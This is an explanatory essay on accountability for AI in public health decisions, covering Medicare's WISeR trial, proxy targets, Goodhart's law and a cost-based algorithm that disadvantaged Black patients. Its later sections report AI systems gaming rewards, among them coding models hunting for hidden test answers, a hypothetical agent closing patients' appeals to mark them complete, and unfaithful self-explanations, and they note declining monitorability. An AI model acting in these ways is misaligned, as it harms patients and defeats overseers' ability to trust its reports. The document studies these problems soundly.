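# Accountability for AI systems that pursue efficiency in public health without human oversight

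## What it means to hold someone to account for a health decision

Health authorities and insurers use software to help decide who gets treatment, how much and how soon. Some of these systems advise a doctor or official, who then decides, while others decide cases that no person reviews. Accountability concerns who has to explain a decision, to whom, and what consequences they can face if the explanation is poor. Accountability is hard to establish when a system refuses or delays care, the patient is harmed as a result, and everyone the patient can reach says that the system decided.

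Something similar happened to Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old from Seattle with a spinal condition that makes standing painful. *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* (Knowles, 2026) reports that Medicare, the US government's insurance programme for people over 65, refused to cover a steroid injection that was part of his treatment. His doctors sent more documents and asked twice more. When the third request was refused, Magnuson learned that an AI system had made the decision.

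Magnuson lives in one of six states where Medicare is testing WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). Doctors there must now get permission in advance for 15 treatments, and private technology companies run the software that assesses their requests. *WISeR payment methodology*, a document from the federal Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), requires a licensed clinician to review every refusal, so the software is not supposed to refuse anyone by itself. If the contractor followed that rule, a clinician reviewed each of Magnuson's three refusals, yet he still came away believing that he had dealt with a bot. People can accept "the system decided" as an explanation even when it is at least half false.

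### The three parts of accountability

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) wrote that the word "accountability" had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions", and proposed a narrow definition. He defined accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum is any body entitled to that explanation, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor, an ombudsman, a medical tribunal or sometimes the people affected.

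Other scholars divide the process in much the same way. Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi (2023), in *Accountability in artificial intelligence*, cite the political scientist Richard Mulgan, whose three stages are information, discussion and rectification. The term "rectification" is useful in health care because a patient in pain usually wants the injection more than a fine for whoever withheld it. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, adds a stage in which the forum's judgement leads to changes in the AI system, on the ground that accountability is meant to protect the next person.

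Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires the possibility of a sanction. Some would count reporting and debate as enough. Bovens thinks the possibility of a sanction separates being held to account from handing over information as a courtesy, and Kun argues that without a sanction there is no accountability. Kun's example is the Magna Carta of 1215, under which any four of 25 elected barons could bring a complaint to the king and demand redress, backed by armed force if he refused. Bovens softens the requirement because an ombudsman usually cannot punish anyone but may still get a wrong put right by reporting it to a parliament that can. By Bovens's test, a hospital ethics committee does not hold a software vendor to account if it can read the vendor's reports but cannot stop the contract or get anyone else to stop it.

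Novelli and colleagues also set out three preconditions for accountability. Both sides must recognise that one has handed over a task and the other will answer for it. The actor must be open to questioning from outside, so a company whose only review is internal is not accountable. The forum's scrutiny must also limit what the actor can do with the power it has received. They then break the relation into seven questions, which can be answered for Magnuson's case.

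| Question | In Magnuson's case |
|---|---|
| In what setting? | Advance permission for treatment under Medicare |
| About what? | The refusal of a steroid injection |
| Who owes the account? | The technology company, its reviewing clinician, and CMS, which chose the company |
| To whom? | The company to CMS; CMS to Congress and the courts; both, one would think, to the patient |
| By which standard? | Accurate decisions, an answer within 72 hours, rules on reporting and communication |
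| How? | New requests and appeals by doctor or patient; CMS's checks on the company |
| What can follow? | For the company, a corrective plan, withheld payment or removal from the scheme; for the patient, a reversed decision |

CMS appears to hold the companies to account fairly fully, including through penalties. However, it judges them on accuracy but pays them according to the money they save. *CMS Introduces Prior Authorization Model That Incorporates Artificial Intelligence in the Process*, from the American College of Physicians, describes this as a possible incentive to deny care. The companies are much less accountable to patients, so a company can account well to CMS for a refusal that it barely explains to the patient. Knowles reports that some of the companies answered doctors' queries readily, while others were hard to reach or struggled to say why they had refused a treatment.

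Medicaid, the US programme for people on low incomes, has a similar problem. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *FairCare Verification* (2026), patients, clinicians and even regulators too often cannot see how a system works, why it produced a decision, or whether a person meaningfully oversaw it. Without this information they have nothing to discuss, so the later stages of accountability never begin.

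The table has three entries under "who", but more people can be involved. *Predicting pandemics, predicting people* (Adam, Osmaan and colleagues, 2026) lists developers, vendors, data managers, epidemiologists, health authorities and end users among those who share accountability for public health AI. Scholars of government call this the problem of many hands, and it long predates machine learning. Bovens lists four ways for a forum to deal with it. It can treat the organisation as a single actor, as courts often do. It can hold the person at the top answerable for everyone below. It can pick any member and hold that member answerable for the whole, which is quick but mostly unfair. Or it can judge each person on their own contribution. Bovens considers the last approach the most adequate morally, but it requires a record of who did what, and an automated process keeps one only if someone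 has set it up to.

### Responsibility, liability, transparency and explanation

People often confuse accountability with related concepts, and a hypothetical case helps to distinguish them. Suppose a regional health authority uses software to rank frail people for home visits during a heatwave. The software ranks one woman near the bottom of the list, nobody visits her, and she dies.

If an engineer at the vendor knew that the software was reading outdated medical records and kept quiet about it, the engineer is morally responsible, meaning that they deserve blame. This is true even if nobody ever traces the fault, no forum asks questions and no court orders a payment.

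Suppose instead that the engineer had spoken up and everyone had been careful. A statute requires the authority to compensate the family of anyone who dies after the software has ranked them low, whether or not anyone was at fault, and a fund pays when it receives a form. The authority is liable, meaning it has a legal duty to pay for harm, but nobody is to blame and nobody has had to explain anything.

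In another version, the authority publishes the program's code and error rates on its website. This is transparency, which Bovens regards as a prerequisite of accountability but not an instance of it, because publishing something does not oblige any particular body to examine it. The authority might instead send the family a clear and truthful letter naming the facts about the woman that lowered her score, from an address that accepts no replies. The letter explains the score, but Adam and colleagues point out that explaining a prediction does not guarantee that those affected can contest it.

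In the last version, the authority's director, who took the job after the death, has to appear before a closed session of a parliamentary committee. The members ask why the authority bought the software, who tested it, and why it is still running. They can order its removal and end the director's career. All three parts of accountability are present, even though the director did nothing wrong, owes no money, says nothing in public, and cannot explain how the model arrived at that one score. The committee wants the director to justify the authority's conduct, which doesn't require seeing inside the model.

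Control is also distinct from accountability. A nurse who can override the ranking has some control over the software, but is accountable for using or not using that power only when somebody can later ask about it and act on the answer.

### Why public health is a special case

A surgeon's error harms an identifiable patient, but public health acts on whole populations. *Artificial intelligence in public health* (Sreya, 2026) describes a field built on prevention and equity, whose decisions affect everyone at once and involve trade-offs that need political legitimacy as well as technical skill. Authorities must therefore justify those decisions openly and democratically, which is difficult when a decision rests on the output of a model that no official can explain.

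Harm on this scale may have no identifiable victim. Suppose a region invites 100,000 people to cancer screening, and in a normal year 200 of them die of cancer. New software changes the order of the invitations, and the next year 220 die. If the software is the cause, about twenty people died because of it, but none of the 220 families can show more than a one-in-eleven chance that their relative was among them. A court that hears one claim at a time could correctly reject them all, even though an auditor comparing the two years would see the harm at once. At least one accountability forum therefore has to look at totals. It also has to look at results for separate groups because, as Adam and colleagues note, a model can score well overall while its predictions are badly off for poorer or marginalised people.

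Public health also involves refusing some services. Knowles cites an estimate by the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission that up to $5.8 billion of Medicare spending in 2022 went on services of minimal benefit. A system that refused only such services would be useful, because it would free money for other uses. A refusal is therefore not in itself evidence of a wrong, and an account of one has to cover both the rationing rule and how it was applied to the patient. The patient may ask whether the system got the facts right, while taxpayers and patients further down the queue may ask whether the rule was sensible.

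Those audiences will not agree, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. A public body faces several forums, each with its own idea of good conduct, and an auditor may praise the same saving that a patients' group condemns. Novelli and colleagues see two ways for this to go wrong. Either nobody is held to account, or procedures pile up to little purpose.

### What the systems do in 2026

Disease surveillance is the use closest to traditional public health. Software combines laboratory reports, clinic visits, wastewater samples, travel data and online posts to spot outbreaks early. Adam and colleagues cite one early-warning system that caught 83.3% of outbreaks, a median of 9.3 days before official confirmation, and 76.9% of its alerts were correct. They caution that such figures may not hold for other places or diseases, and that an alert is best treated as a reason to investigate. These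 programs run continuously and nobody approves each signal, but a person is normally involved before a signal leads to any measure that affects the public.

The most common clinical use of AI is probably diagnosis. *Is your doctor's AI safe?* (2025), from the World Health Organization's European office, reports that 32 of the 50 countries it surveyed already had AI-assisted diagnostics, mostly for reading images, and half had chatbots for patients. Nine in ten countries named efficiency and productivity among their motives, slightly fewer than named better care. Only 8% had standards for who is liable when such a system causes harm. These figures are probably already out of date, since the data for the EU countries date from between June 2024 and March 2025, according to *Artificial intelligence is reshaping health systems*, from the United Nations information office UNRIC.

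Other systems allocate care or decide who pays for it. *The robot decides. The algorithms taking charge of our health* (Weisenberger, 2026) reports that an algorithm in Australia judges how much support older people need. In the United States, 84% of 93 insurance companies told state regulators that they use AI or machine learning, though for a wide range of tasks and not only for coverage decisions, according to *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation. It adds that AI can help insurers sort claims and make coverage decisions "often without any human involvement in the process". Cost is an open motive, and *As AI Makes More Health Coverage Decisions, the Risks to Patients Grow*, by Tahir and Norman, reports that executives of nearly every major US health insurer have told Wall Street analysts that AI in coverage decisions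 would save money.

American rules that require human review mostly require it for refusals. KFF gives the examples of Medicare Advantage, the privately run branch of Medicare, and of Illinois, where only a clinical peer may refuse care as medically unnecessary. Approvals can go through without review, which seems reasonable because a wrong approval seldom hurts the patient who asked for it. But a rule on reviewing refusals also gives clinicians no reason to look at a request that sits in a queue for a month. Under the WISeR trial, doctors expected answers within 72 hours, but Knowles quotes the policy director of Washington's state medical association on patients who waited four weeks or longer. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that doctors and patients have called the trial "horrendous", while federal officials defend advance permission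 as a way to reduce fraud and contain costs.

### Rules, predictors and agents

"AI" covers at least three kinds of system here, and a forum has to put different questions to the people behind each.

A fixed-rule algorithm follows instructions that somebody wrote, such as to approve a scan if the patient is over 50 and has had the symptom for six weeks. Insurers have used such decision trees for years. A forum can read the rule and ask its writer why it requires six weeks rather than four.

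A learned predictor uses a formula derived from past cases. An insurer might train a predictor on old claims to estimate whether a new claim would have succeeded. Nobody wrote the formula, and often nobody can read it, but people chose the data, the quantity to predict and the score at which a claim fails, and a forum can question them about those choices.

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps and acts on the results, instead of giving a person a score. A forum therefore has more to reconstruct: what the agent did at each step, which actions its operators allowed, and when it was required to stop and call a person.

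How autonomous a system is, in the sense of acting without a person approving each step, has little to do with how sophisticated it is. A crude rule can refuse thousands of claims unsupervised, and an advanced agent can wait for a person's approval every time. Since early 2026, Utah has let a company named Doctronic use an agent, which for now does wait for approval, to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes and depression. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that 192 drugs are eligible and that physicians are to review the agent's output for the first 250 patients. The state's medical board objected that the agent would authorise refills without the necessary clinical oversight. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that in the first phase a licensed physician approves every renewal before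 it goes to a pharmacy.

In the first five months, the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and the physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, so neither figure is very reliable. Taken at face value, they mean that a physician disagreed with roughly one in eleven of the renewals the agent would have sent through. Some of those disagreements may have been trivial, but during the first phase each can be traced to a named doctor.

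## How a target of efficiency can lead a system to do harm

Before software can rank patients or schedule care, someone has to decide what counts as a good result. A health authority wants its patients to be well, but it cannot measure that directly, so it uses a proxy, which is a measurable stand-in such as visits made, days in hospital or money spent. An optimiser is a system that selects the available actions that score highest on some measure, and in practice that measure is nearly always a proxy.

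People choose a proxy because it tracks what they care about in the cases they have seen. At first, patients usually do better as the proxy improves. But an optimiser compares many more options than a manager would, and it selects the ones that score well, including some that do patients little good or even hurt them. This can happen without malice or a programming error.

### An invented example: 600 hours of nursing

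Suppose a district nursing service has 600 hours of nurses' time this month and 800 patients who are each due a visit. 600 of the patients live nearby. Visiting one of them takes an hour, including travel, and every 50 visits prevent one hospital admission on average. The other 200 live in remote villages. Visiting one of them takes three hours, but every 10 visits prevent one admission, because these patients are sicker and rarely see anyone else. Seeing everybody would take 1,200 hours, so the service buys scheduling software to choose whom to visit. The software maximises visits per hour.

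| How the nurses spend 600 hours | Visits | Visits per hour | Admissions averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on nearby patients | 600 | 1.00 | 12 |
| Half on each group | 400 | 0.67 | 16 |
| All on remote patients | 200 | 0.33 | 20 |

The software picks the top row, which is the worst of the three for keeping people out of hospital. Visits per hour is still a reasonable measure in many settings. If two nurses both work in town, or both work in the villages, the one who makes more visits prevents more admissions. A manager who tested the measure on either group would conclude that it worked. It fails only when someone uses it to choose between the groups, as the scheduler does. If the nurses used to split their time evenly, the software raises the number of visits by half but reduces the number of admissions they prevent by a quarter.

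The bottom row isn't obviously right either. It leaves 600 people without a visit, and the service may owe them something even if few of them would have been admitted to hospital. Admissions averted is a better proxy than visits per hour, but it is still a proxy, and the service can only estimate it because nobody can observe an admission that didn't happen.

Now suppose the villages complain, and the service adds a second measure, the share of patients with open files who received a visit. The nearby-only schedule scores 75% on this, or 600 out of 800. Suppose the software may also close the file of anyone who has had no contact with the service for 60days, a sensible way to remove people who have died or moved away. The remote patients have had no contact because the software sent nobody to see them. It closes their 200 files, and the score rises to 100% without any extra visits. The 20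 admissions that visits could have prevented still happen, but those patients no longer appear in the service's figures, so an auditor who starts from the open files will find nothing wrong.

### Four ways a measure can fail

The general problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who described it in 1975 in work on monetary policy. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which often occur together.

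Regressional Goodhart is the simplest form. The measure equals the goal plus some random error, so selecting the highest scores also selects for luck. If quality and error both follow a bell curve and vary by the same amount, a hospital that scores ten points above average is typically only five points better than average. For example, Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, note that surgeons' patient death rates are so low, at about 2%, that one extra death dramatically changes a surgeon's results for the year. If 100 equally skilled surgeons each performed 100 operations at that risk, chance alone would give about 13 of them no deaths and about five of them five or more. A league table would rank those 13 as the best. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure, so no forum can reasonably demand a proxy without it.

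Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes the measure outside the range where anyone has observed its link with the goal. A hospital might find that patients who go home after five days do better than those who stay eight, perhaps because they pick up fewer infections. Software that keeps shortening stays will eventually discharge people after one day, and the old data don't cover stays that short. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because behaviour can change sharply as a system scales up.

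In causal Goodhart, someone changes the value of a measure in a way that doesn't affect the goal. Suppose an authority notices that people who collect their repeat prescriptions on time are admitted to hospital less often, so it starts posting the drugs to everyone automatically. On-time supply reaches 100%, but admissions stay the same because collecting prescriptions on time had mostly been a sign that someone was coping well at home.

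Adversarial Goodhart occurs when a second party with its own aims reacts to the measure. England once set a target for family doctors to see patients within 48 hours. Bevan and Hood recount that, during the 2005 election campaign, a voter told Prime Minister Tony Blair that many practices had responded by refusing to book appointments more than 48 hours ahead. Paying WISeR's contractors according to the savings they make creates a similar temptation to game the measure.

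The closed files in the nursing example could fit either of the last two categories. If the service runs the software itself, it has spoiled its own measure by accident. If a contractor runs it, is paid by the score and knows what is happening to the files, the contractor is gaming the service. The database would look the same in both cases, so a forum would have to ask who knew what was happening and who gained from it.

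How much damage a proxy does depends partly on how often it is very wrong. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove this in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, where they call the distribution of very large gaps between measure and goal the "tail". Suppose a score for picking out the sickest patients is usually wrong by a little. The top 3% will still be sicker than average, though less so than their scores suggest. If instead a few records are wildly wrong, say because a clerk merged two patients' histories, the very top of the list will consist mostly of errors, and being more selective won't help. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when pushing the measure further is useless, and strong when it does harm, as the nursing schedule did.

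### When cost stood in for need

In the best-known real case in health care, nobody gamed the target. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program that American health systems used to find patients with complex needs for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. At the hospital studied, patients with risk scores in the top 3% qualified automatically, and doctors were asked to consider enrolling anyone else above the 55th percentile. The program used a year of insurance claims to predict each patient's costs for the next year. Its makers had deliberately left race out of the data.

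The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, so the score predicted cost almost equally well for both groups. But the hospital used the score to identify patients' health needs, and at the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%.

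Health care costs depend on how easily people get care as well as on how ill they are. Black patients in the sample had costs $1,801 lower per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to likely causes such as poor transport, competing demands from work and childcare, mistrust of the health system and doctors' attitudes. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a White patient to reach the same score. When the researchers simulated a selection without this gap in health, the Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

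Doctors could have corrected for this but mostly didn't. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who entered the programme, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose at random among patients with similar scores. A difference that small could be due to chance.

Changing what the program predicted reduced the bias. Obermeyer and colleagues trained new versions on the same kind of data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the program predicted cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The second version was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, which matters to a hospital that also wants to save money. The manufacturer then repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million of its own patient records and found the same bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. An index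 that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced that excess by 84%, to 7,758. The index was an experiment, and in 2019 the researchers and the company were still planning to include improvements in a future version.

New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to the manufacturer's parent company, UnitedHealth Group, on 25 October 2019, telling it to show that the product was not discriminatory or stop using it, according to the news outlet Government Technology. UnitedHealth answered that the researchers had found the model "highly predictive of cost", which was true but did not address the complaint. Optum, the subsidiary that made the product, had a better argument. As Morse reports in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*, it called the study's conclusions misleading because health systems use many kinds of information besides cost to select patients. Health systems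 can do this, but the enrolment figures suggest that the other information made little difference at this hospital.

UnitedHealth's answer also shows why ordinary testing misses the problem. An accuracy test compares the program's predictions with the thing it predicts, and by that standard the program was accurate. In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide for organisations that use such tools, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) argue that no automated check can reveal a wrong target, so a person has to state what the program should predict and compare that with what it does predict. They imagine an employee asking the head of a population health team which variable the team's "risk engine" predicts. The team leader, a bit confused, says it predicts risk, and the employee has to read the developer's promotional material to find out that it predicts cost. Such a team leader could not give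 a forum a useful account of the system, even if they were willing to try.

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that adding information to a model can improve its predictions of a proxy while worsening its predictions of the real outcome. Distance from a hospital could have this effect. If two patients had the same medical bills last year, but one lives next to a hospital and the other lives two hours away, the distant patient was probably sicker, since it takes more illness to run up the same bill when care is hard to reach. That patient will probably also cost less next year, because care will still be hard to reach. A cost predictor that uses distance will therefore lower the score of the patient who probably needs more help.

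### Hospital targets in England

People under pressure to meet a target produce similar results without any software. From 2001 the English health department published a star rating for each hospital, ambulance service and other public health organisation, based on about 50 targets. Under this regime, which Bevan and Hood call "targets and terror", managers whose organisations did badly risked public shaming and dismissal.

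The reported improvements were large. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004. By March 2003, almost nobody in England was waiting more than a year for planned hospital admission. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings, the figures were 10%, 16% and 22%. Since 1996, ambulance services had been expected to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but some managed only 40%. Once the target counted towards the star ratings, even the worst service got close to 70%. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, note that the other UK countries had the same ambulance target but did not build it into a ranking.

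Some of these figures were false. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times, and some of the records had a suspicious spike at eight minutes. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside the emergency department until staff were sure of seeing them within four hours of entry. Others met a limit on how long patients could wait on trolleys by putting the trolleys in hallways and calling them beds. There were strong allegations that human managers at some ambulance services had moved depots from the countryside into towns, following the same pattern as the nursing schedule.

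The worst documented harm occurred at a hospital that met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. No figures were false, but at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years. The harm came to light because staff had filled in clinical incident forms, which were not part of the target system.

The targets may still have been worth setting. The writer Nicholas Timmins, quoted in a London School of Economics account of Bevan's research, has "no doubt" that they worked by making managers concentrate on waiting times. Bevan and Hood say that nobody knows how much of the improvement was real, because nobody audited the figures systematically. Patient surveys suggest that some of it was. The share of patients who said they had spent less than four hours in the emergency department rose from 69% to 77% in two years, although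 the official figure by then was 96%.

Proxies also fail when people use them, but human organisations sometimes stop themselves. Bevan and Hood describe a London hospital trust, St George's, that twice reported its own poor results in heart and lung transplants and suspended the work before the government acted. A scheduler that maximises visits per hour will not stop itself unless someone has specified when it should.

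### Goals that people set and goals acquired in training

Visits per hour and next year's cost are both targets that people set. If pursuing such a target hurts the people the system is meant to serve, the target is a harmful goal, even if whoever set it meant well. AI models can also acquire harmful goals that nobody chose.

This can happen in reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model tries many responses and an automatic check rewards those that pass. Training strengthens whatever earned the reward, including tricks that satisfy the check without doing the task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes specification gaming, where a system meets the literal objective but misses its purpose, from reward hacking, where it exploits the measuring mechanism. In the nursing example, visiting only nearby patients would be specification gaming, and closing the files would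 be closer to reward hacking.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) judged that the models it studied were not capable enough to deliberately manipulate the measures used to score them, but that later models might be. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* says that by 2025 the evaluation organisation METR had reported reward hacking by OpenAI's o3. It also cites research showing that training a model on trivial hacks can lead it to find new ones and sometimes to behave harmfully in unrelated ways.

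In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave leading coding models hard programming problems in an environment built so that the answers could not leak. Nearly every model still looked for the answers. The models searched the project's history for the official fix, then the version-control system's underlying storage, then the file system for a newer copy of the program or the hidden tests. They did this mostly on the hardest problems, and some went much further than others. Gui concludes that the models had picked up a "learned shortcut" from earlier training environments where the answers did leak.

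That conclusion is plausible, but outsiders can't easily confirm it. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that companies keep their training methods secret, which makes it impossible to isolate the effect of the rewards, so its researchers trained small open models themselves. Their experiments involved code and simple games, and how often such habits carry over to health administration is an open question.

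In a hypothetical case, an insurer buys an AI agent to work through a backlog of patients' appeals and instructs it to resolve each one correctly. During training, the developer had rewarded the agent whenever a task's status changed to "complete". The agent now asks patients for documents they have already sent, and marks an appeal as complete when no reply arrives within a week. This shrinks the backlog quickly, but nobody at the insurer or the developer asked the agent to do it.

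The difference affects who is accountable and for what. When people set the harmful goal, a forum can ask them why they chose it and whether they looked for cases where it would fail. The relevant evidence is in contracts, specifications and minutes. In the case Obermeyer and colleagues studied, the manufacturer would have to justify predicting cost, and the hospital would have to justify treating predicted cost as need.

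If the model acquired the goal in training, the insurer can truthfully say it asked for something else. The developer then has to explain what it rewarded, what shortcuts its training allowed and how it tested for them. The developer alone holds most of that evidence, so a forum that can summon the insurer but not the developer will learn very little. The insurer still has to answer for what it controlled, including whether the agent could close appeals by itself and whether anyone checked a sample of those it closed. If each company can blame the other and neither did anything clearly wrong, the case starts to resemble what philosophers call a responsibility gap.

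In practice the two kinds of goal overlap, because an acquired goal usually begins with a proxy that somebody set earlier. The developer in the example chose "complete" as a proxy for "resolved". Tracing the goal back tends to lead to a person, though that person often works for a different organisation from the one the patient is complaining about.

### The objection that software has no goals

Some readers will object that talk of goals is misleading because software doesn't want anything. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) expresses a similar doubt in its title. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) treats whether a system pursues goals as a fundamental question for governing AI, but describes the evidence that AI systems deliberately "scheme" as limited and often anecdotal.

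The objection is correct about the cost predictor, which was a formula with no aims, but it does not change the explanation of the harm. Sick people missed out on help because a hospital selected patients by the formula's output. A proxy and a selection rule, both supplied by people, are enough to explain that harm.

The objection is stronger for acquired goals, because "goal" can suggest an intention for which there is no good evidence. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) avoids this problem by using what philosophers call the intentional stance. One can describe a system as an agent to the extent that it adapts its actions as if it had beliefs and goals, without deciding whether it has a mind. The description fits better the more reliably the system reaches the same result in different circumstances. It fits the models that Gui tested fairly well, because they tried another route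 to the answer when one failed. Gui also says that this behaviour is not a sign of intelligence, which is consistent with describing the models as agents in this sense.

A developer can test whether the appeals agent behaves as if its goal were to close appeals. If the agent merely has a faulty rule about missing documents, correcting the rule will end the problem. If it does behave as if it had that goal, it will probably find another way to close appeals, such as classifying them as duplicates. A regulator would need to know which is true before deciding whether to accept a quick repair or take the agent out of service.

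## Whether the AI system itself can be called to account

When an insurer's AI agent closes a patient's appeal, the patient may find that nobody accepts the blame. The insurer told the agent to resolve appeals correctly, and the developer has never heard of the patient. Only the agent handled the file, so a tribunal might reasonably want to question it. Questioning the agent would meet Bovens's definition of accountability only if the agent can explain and justify what it did, respond to questions and judgement, and face consequences.

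Kun thinks an AI system can meet these conditions in principle, but that too much of today's AI meets none of them. Kun represents the stages of accountability as a chain and gives each step a probability, because a case can stall at any step. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses 1,000 patients. Of these, 400 ask why, 200 get an answer specific enough to dispute, 50 get a hearing, and five hearings lead the insurer to change the software. A wrong refusal then has a one in 200 chance of improving the system.

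Kun's claim is weaker than it sounds, because in most of the examples a "responsible party" answers on the AI's behalf. It is good for an AI's makers to answer for it, but this leaves open whether the AI could answer for itself.

### Whether it can give a true account

Agents built on language models can explain themselves fluently on request. Many also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and an operator can store that text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes such text as a rare opportunity, because people can read it for signs that a model intends to misbehave. The paper adds that this method misses some misbehaviour and may not last.

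An AI system's explanation may not match what drove its decision. An investigator can check by rerunning a case with one detail changed. Suppose the appeals agent closes a file and gives a missing form as the reason. The investigator supplies the form, and the agent still closes the file. The investigator then deletes the note saying that the appeal is 60 days old, and the agent leaves the file open. If this happens consistently over many runs, the age of the appeal drove the decision and the explanation was false.

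Training can also change the reasons a model gives. In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of each of three small open models on everyday rules about fairness and cheating, drawn from Reddit discussions, and a second copy on inverted, self-interested versions of those rules. They then gave the models 100 dilemmas, such as whether an assistant that discovers a user's secret should reveal it to the user's partner. The original models mostly gave reasons based on safety and transparency. The copies trained on inverted rules justified concealment as a way to protect the user or avoid trouble, sometimes using safety language such as "setting boundaries". The actions the models chose and the reasons they gave diverged systematically. A standing instruction from the operator could suppress or bring out the self-interested pattern.

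A tribunal would be wary of an AI system's explanation of its own conduct if the developer could alter it beforehand, just as it would be wary of a witness whose employer could rewrite the testimony. *Follow the Norm* nevertheless defends using such explanations as evidence, because a forum judges the account an actor offers and cannot see anyone's inner workings. Even an explanation made up afterwards can reveal which norms a model absorbed in training. The paper does not claim that the model is legally or morally responsible. Its argument is fair for auditors trying to trace a fault to its source, but it helps the patient less, because courts check even a human witness's word against other evidence when they can.

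Newer models may make the comparison harder. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two properties that could make written reasoning less informative: how well a model solves problems without writing down its reasoning, and how far it can control what its written reasoning contains. The first improves as the underlying model gets better at predicting text, and some later training can increase the second. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. Two months earlier, *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reported that safety researchers think OpenAI's Astra model reasons less in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote the 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes.

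The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before release, has also found that AI systems are becoming harder to monitor. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening in the Institute's tests, some faster than they had anticipated. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) counts being able to understand, after an incident, what happened as part of oversight, and an accountability forum needs that understanding.

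These findings mean that a forum should not base a judgement on the agent's explanation alone, although they don't come from health administration and don't show that models usually misstate their reasons. A log kept by separate software is better evidence. In the appeals case, it would show the agent requesting documents the insurer already had, then closing each file a week later, so a reader could find the fault without questioning the agent. Logs matter even more when agents do things nobody asked for. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) lists several such incidents from that year, including one in which Anthropic's agents submitted a false tip to a real police department. It argues that advances in capability must not come at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise AI.

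Secrecy can prevent an account as effectively as a misleading explanation. Kun describes how the Houston school district rated teachers with a proprietary algorithm and used the ratings to decide pay rises and dismissals. Neither the teachers nor the district could find out how the software produced the ratings. About a decade passed before the teachers won in court and the district stopped using the algorithm.

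### Whether it can answer a challenge

In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) make the most direct attempt to make software itself answerable. They ask what an agent would need in order to give accounts to others, demand accounts from them, and improve as a result.

In their invented example, robots and drones from several countries work under a human operator after an earthquake. A supply robot gives way to a rescue robot, takes another route and meets an obstacle that isn't on the map. It arrives hours late, by which time the wounded are much worse. The operator asks why the robot didn't request a new aerial survey. The robot replies that its rules allow this only when the map is at least a day old, and this one was two hours old. The operator lowers the limit to one hour for all the robots, sends a large drone with the supplies, and orders more frequent mapping.

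The operator postpones the drones' maintenance to make time for the extra flights. A few days later, several drones stop working, and the operator's supervisor finds that the operator never asked a technician about the risk. The supervisor then makes it compulsory to consult a technician about such risks.

The robot's answer was useful because it identified a rule that someone could change, and it had little to do with punishment. Cranefield and Oren distinguish four remedies: correcting the error, sanctioning whoever was responsible, paying compensation, and preventing a repetition. The operator corrects the error by sending the supplies and prevents a repetition by changing the rule, and nobody fines the robot or switches it off. A patient who wants treatment might be satisfied with the same two remedies.

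To answer as the robot did, an agent has to record the situation at each decision, the options it considered, its reasons for choosing one, and the result. It would then have to select the relevant parts, since a human questioner is unlikely to have time for the whole record. How to make that selection is an open research question, and leaving it to the agent raises the worry again that its account may not be truthful.

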